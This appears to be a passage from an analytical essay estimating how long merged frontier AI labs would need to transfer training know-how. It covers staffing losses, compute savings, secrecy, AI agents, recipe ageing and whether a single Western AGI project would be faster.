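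The combined company does not seem to be short of chips, since Kan and colleagues estimate that it was selling $26 billion of computing a year to Anthropic and Google. Yet in November Musk said that Grok 4.8, then unreleased, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. He predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, which would be early 2027. Even if it does, outsiders will have trouble telling how much Cursor's engineers contributed unless the company publishes tests of the model with and without their methods.

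## How long merged AI teams would need

No outsider has measured how long one frontier lab takes to learn another's methods. Google's merger of its AI labs and Meta's hiring are the closest cases, but Google's labs already shared much of their software, and Meta's recruits could not bring software from their previous employers. Any estimate therefore has to combine smaller pieces of evidence.

Suppose two leading labs, A and B, come under one management, and B's engineers set out to learn A's methods. Both labs already train large language models and have plenty of chips. The law no longer restricts what they tell each other, and the company keeps both training stacks running. The ranges below are judgements, and some rest on a single case.

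### Three end points

| What lab B's engineers can do | Likely time |
|---|---|
| Run lab A's recipe on lab A's stack | 1–2 months |
| Run it on lab B's own stack | 4–7 months |
| Build a better model than either lab could from its own recipe | 9–15 months |

To reach the first end point, lab B's engineers have to match lab A's loss and test scores with lab A's staff only answering questions. A trial run with a tenth of the full compute should be enough, since no company would willingly pay to retrain a finished model at full size. A trial that small can miss faults, as Marin's did.

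Moving the recipe to lab B's stack changes the chips, the number formats or the software, and any of these changes can spoil a setting that used to work. Downing reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that Anthropic has contracts for both GPUs and Google's TPUs, and a lab that trains on both should find the move easier because it has more practice.

The owners would want a merger to reach the third end point. That end point takes longest to reach, partly because any new model takes months to train. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a page of notes on the forum LessWrong, cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months.

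### Four parts of the know-how

| Part | Time to learn | Case behind the range |
|---|---|---|
| Code and records | 2–6 weeks | *DAPO*'s team matched DeepSeek in about eight weeks without its code |
| Data pipelines | 1–4 months | The Tülu 3 team spent four months on post-training, mostly absorbing outside methods and data |
| Operating skill | 3–6 months | TSMC's Arizona plant took six months from first wafers to matching yields |
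| Judgement about what to try | 6–15 months | OpenAI spent six months rebuilding its pretraining, and Google's merged labs needed 15 months to top a ranking |

Teams can learn all four at once, so the four times shouldn't be added together. Reaching the first end point mostly requires code and records, because lab B can copy lab A's finished training text without understanding how lab A made it. Lab B needs the data pipeline only when it wants new text. Acquiring operating skill takes at least one large run, however good the notes are.

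Data may be the most valuable part to move early. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports results from small models trained on different combinations of public recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newest text cut the compute needed to reach the same test scores by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, and adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores. Lab B could therefore adopt lab A's data without its architecture and still expect most of the data's benefit.

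That conclusion is less secure at the frontier. GPT-3 used about 30,000 times as much compute as the largest of these models. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well. They also think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a test on small models can't measure.

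### The same merger with and without a fifth of the staff

In the first version of this example, all of lab A's staff stay and want to help. In the second, 20% of them leave at the start. That share is between the two rates in Kim's study of start-ups, where 12% of ordinary hires and 33% of acquired workers left within a year.

| Step | Weeks if everyone stays | Weeks if a fifth leave |
|---|---|---|
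| Match lab A's small tests on its stack | 3 | 5 |
| Trial run with a tenth of full compute | 3 | 3 |
| Move the recipe to lab B's stack | 10 | 14 |
| Repeat the trial run there | 3 | 3 |
| Test combined methods for a new model | 8 | 14 |
| Full pretraining run | 15 | 15 |
| Remaining post-training | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **48** | **60** |

If everyone stays, lab B reaches the first end point after 6 weeks, the second after 19 and the third after 48, or about 11 months. If a fifth leave, those times rise to 8, 25 and 60 weeks. The trial runs take three weeks because a tenth of a 15-week run is a week and a half, and the example allows for one complete restart.

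The extra 12 weeks come from two sources. Suppose lab A's stack has 40 parts that someone has to understand well. One person understands each of the first 10, two people share each of the next 20, and three people share each of the last 10. If each person has a 20% chance of leaving, independently of the others, the company should expect to lose every expert on about three parts:

10 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.2² + 10 × 0.2³ ≈ 2.9

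*DAPO*'s team found five missing changes in eight weeks, so a reasonable guess is two weeks for each of the three lost parts, or six weeks in all. One causes trouble on lab A's own stack, and the other two cause trouble during the move. Most lost knowledge does little harm while the old software runs unchanged. Similarly, builders who copied a working laser got its short leads without knowing why they mattered.

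The teams spend the other six weeks on extra experiments. Lab B's engineers won't have acquired lab A's judgement by week 19, so lab A's researchers have to help choose what goes into the new model. When some of those researchers are gone, the teams must test choices that the missing people could have made from experience.

Assuming that people leave independently is optimistic. If everyone who understands a part leaves together, the expected loss rises from about three parts to eight, and the total from 60 weeks to 70. The company can reduce the loss by finding the ten parts with only one expert and training a second person for each before anyone leaves. This lowers the expected loss among those ten from two parts to 0.4. Mark Chen of OpenAI told Core Memory that he aims to identify and keep the key people rather than keep every researcher. A merged company would have to identify the key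 people on a team it barely knows, and keep them.

### What a transferred recipe saves

The time a recipe saves depends on people, but the compute it saves is easier to calculate. If a project's final run costs 1 unit, the whole project costs K units, where K is the experiment multiplier:

| | K = 5 | K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 4 units | 1 unit |
| Final run | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| Total | 5 units | 2 units |

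If lab A's recipe lets lab B skip three-quarters of its experiments, lab B saves 3 units, or 60% of its budget. The two trial runs in the worked example would use 0.4 units, including restarts, leaving a net saving of 2.6. Lab B could instead keep its budget and train a larger model. With 10 units, for example, its final run could use 5 units at K = 2, compared with 2 units at K = 5.

The saving is this large only if lab B would otherwise have repeated lab A's experiments. Training a new model raises questions that neither lab has answered. OpenAI had all its GPT-4 files and still needed a year to prepare for GPT-4.5.

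Frontier labs seem to spend most of their research compute on work other than final runs. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic is among those who consider experiments essential before a long and costly run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The best figures come from Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), which compares what three companies spent on compute for research and development (R&D) with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. The last column is 1 divided by the share.

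| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share on final runs | Implied K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

These values are well above the 1.5 to 2.7 that teams reported for OPT, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, but they cover a whole company's research, including models it never released and ideas that may become useful years later. They also measure spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

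The figure for OpenAI is also rough. Epoch AI took the $5 billion from press reports on investor documents, which included a forecast for the last quarter. It also had to assume over how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs. For GPT-4.5, it estimated 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour, which gives a cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. Chen's remark that OpenAI spends more compute on exploration than on training its released models is at least consistent with the estimate.

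If followers learn from leaders, they should need fewer experiments and use a larger share of their compute for final training runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai does not, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% if its video models are excluded. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. More data may become available, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they divide their compute.

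The chips freed may matter more than the money saved. Most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D, according to Downing. Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If a final run cost $1 billion, a saving of 2.6 units would equal about three and a half weeks of spending at that third-quarter rate.

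### Rivalry, secrecy and AI agents

The first version of the example assumes that lab A's people want to help. If they answer questions but volunteer nothing, as some of the laser physicists did, each detail they withhold could delay lab B by about two weeks, as much as if the person who knew it had left. They would have a strong motive to withhold details if they expected the company to keep only one of the two stacks, or only one of the two research directors.

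Pay could make this worse. Chen said that OpenAI did not match Meta's offers dollar for dollar, and that people stayed for a fraction of what Meta would have paid. He had an interest in saying so. If two labs with such different pay merged, engineers could find that new colleagues doing the same job earned several times as much. The company would then be asking the lower-paid team to train the higher-paid one, or the reverse. Raising everyone to the higher level would cost a lot, though perhaps less than losing the few people who understand a critical part of the work.

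Security rules could cause longer delays than rivalry. In September 2026, Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* that security researchers had used Claude to hack into OpenAI and reach many of its algorithmic secrets. A merged company would have two labs' secrets to lose, so its security staff would have good reason to limit who can see what.

There seems to be no published measurement of how much such rules slow an AI lab. But if 30 questions each held up the work in turn, and each took two working days to clear, the delays would add 12 weeks, as much as losing a fifth of the staff did in the example. The damage could be greater for details that lab B doesn't know it is missing. Under a need-to-know rule, an engineer has to explain what she needs, which she can't do in cases of mismatched salience. It would be safer to clear a small group from both labs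 to see everything than to give many people access to separate pieces.

AI agents would shorten the time a merged team needs. An agent can read a whole codebase much faster than an engineer can, list every setting that differs between two stacks, and draft the handover notes. Anthropic said in September that AI now "leads" more than a quarter of its R&D work, so frontier labs are willing to give agents substantial tasks. The experiments with agents suggest that they would help most with code, records and small tests.

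Agents would shorten the whole schedule by less. In the first version of the example, 21 of the 48 weeks are spent on matching results, moving the recipe and testing new combinations. If agents halved that time, the total would still be about 37 weeks, because the training runs and the remaining post-training would take as long as before. More chips might shorten those steps.

### How fast know-how goes out of date

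Lab A's recipe also gets older while lab B is learning it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the evaluator METR, analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each model's loss on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of training. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

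At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.078 in six months, which would have taken three and a half years at the old rate. By this measure, a recipe would be as outdated by the time lab B had spent six months learning it as a three-and-a-half-year-old recipe used to be.

The comparison probably exaggerates how quickly the knowledge itself loses value. Both larger runs and better methods lower the loss, and a new recipe usually keeps most of the old one's choices. The pace also may not last. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the recent fall partly reflects a backlog, and another lab's methods may be losing value more slowly.

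Pretraining loss also can't show how fast post-training knowledge goes out of date, because it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan (2026) pointed this out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. *DAPO* gives some idea of how fast that knowledge goes out of date, since other researchers had found better alternatives to parts of its recipe within seven months.

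Exact settings probably go out of date first. Diagnostic habits, such as checking the data loader when a loss curve looks too noisy, should last longer because new software keeps producing the same kinds of fault. Lab B should therefore spend more time learning how lab A finds new settings than memorising its current ones.

Ageing also limits how long the company can follow Intel's rule of copying exactly. Freezing lab A's recipe for the six weeks of the first end point would do little harm, even at the new pace. If the company froze it for all 19 weeks, lab B would end up with an exact copy of a recipe lab A had stopped using. After the first trial run, it would make more sense for some of lab B's engineers to work on lab A's next model while others move the stack.

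### Whether one project would be faster than several

Some proposals go further than merging two labs and would combine all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how this would affect the speed of development. Pooling chips could speed the project up, but more bureaucracy and less innovation could slow it down. China might also respond by centralizing its own work or trying to obstruct the American project. Forethought was unsure which effects would be larger. It tentatively concluded that centralizing would be a bad idea because of the danger of concentrating power, not because of the effect on speed.

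K helps show how much labs could gain by pooling. Suppose two labs each have 10 units of compute a year and a K of 5, so each uses 8 units for experiments and 2 for a final run. If half of each lab's experiments duplicate the other's, together they need 12 units for experiments instead of 16. That leaves 8 units for one final run, four times as much as either lab would use alone. But a larger run may need larger experiments. If K stays at 5, the final run gets 4 units, only twice as much as each lab's original run.

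Compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to You. At the faster rate, a lab doubles its spending in six months and quadruples it in a year. Pooling would therefore give each lab a one-time head start of 6 to 12 months on the compute it could expect to have anyway. In the worked example, the teams spend 27 weeks learning and testing before the full run starts. A lab working alone would need some of that time too, but the rest could cancel much of a six-month head start. The two labs may also have chips that can't easily work together on one run.

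Shared methods could also speed up progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic got the same gain from reinforcement learning about a year later. If so, a merger in 2024 might have saved Anthropic several months. However, many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents, and a lab can be late because it chose other priorities rather than because it lacked the know-how.

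How long merged teams would need depends heavily on what "one project" means. The forum version of Forethought's essay *Should there be just one western AGI project?* counts both merging all the projects and closing all but the leader as centralizing. Closing the others would free their chips but might scatter their staff, in which case the surviving project would gain little of their know-how. An appendix to the same version argues that rising costs do not make a single project inevitable, because two projects can survive if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of building it.

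Sceptics of centralization also argue that management matters. Thousands of small decisions about hiring, code and failed runs affect how fast a lab moves, and a badly run project could waste a large advantage in compute. With several labs, the best-run one can pull ahead, but a single project depends on whatever managers it happens to get. Historical cases give little evidence either way. The Manhattan Project is a poor test because there were hardly any rival Western projects to merge. Some people think fusion research slowed when funding concentrated on one reactor design, but others reply that better designs had to wait for better magnets.

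A single project would also have no Western rival to compare results with. *DAPO*'s team knew that its first run had fallen short because it could make that kind of comparison. The project could keep some of this benefit by letting two internal teams work separately on the same problem, but it would then have to run some of the duplicate experiments that the merger was supposed to remove.
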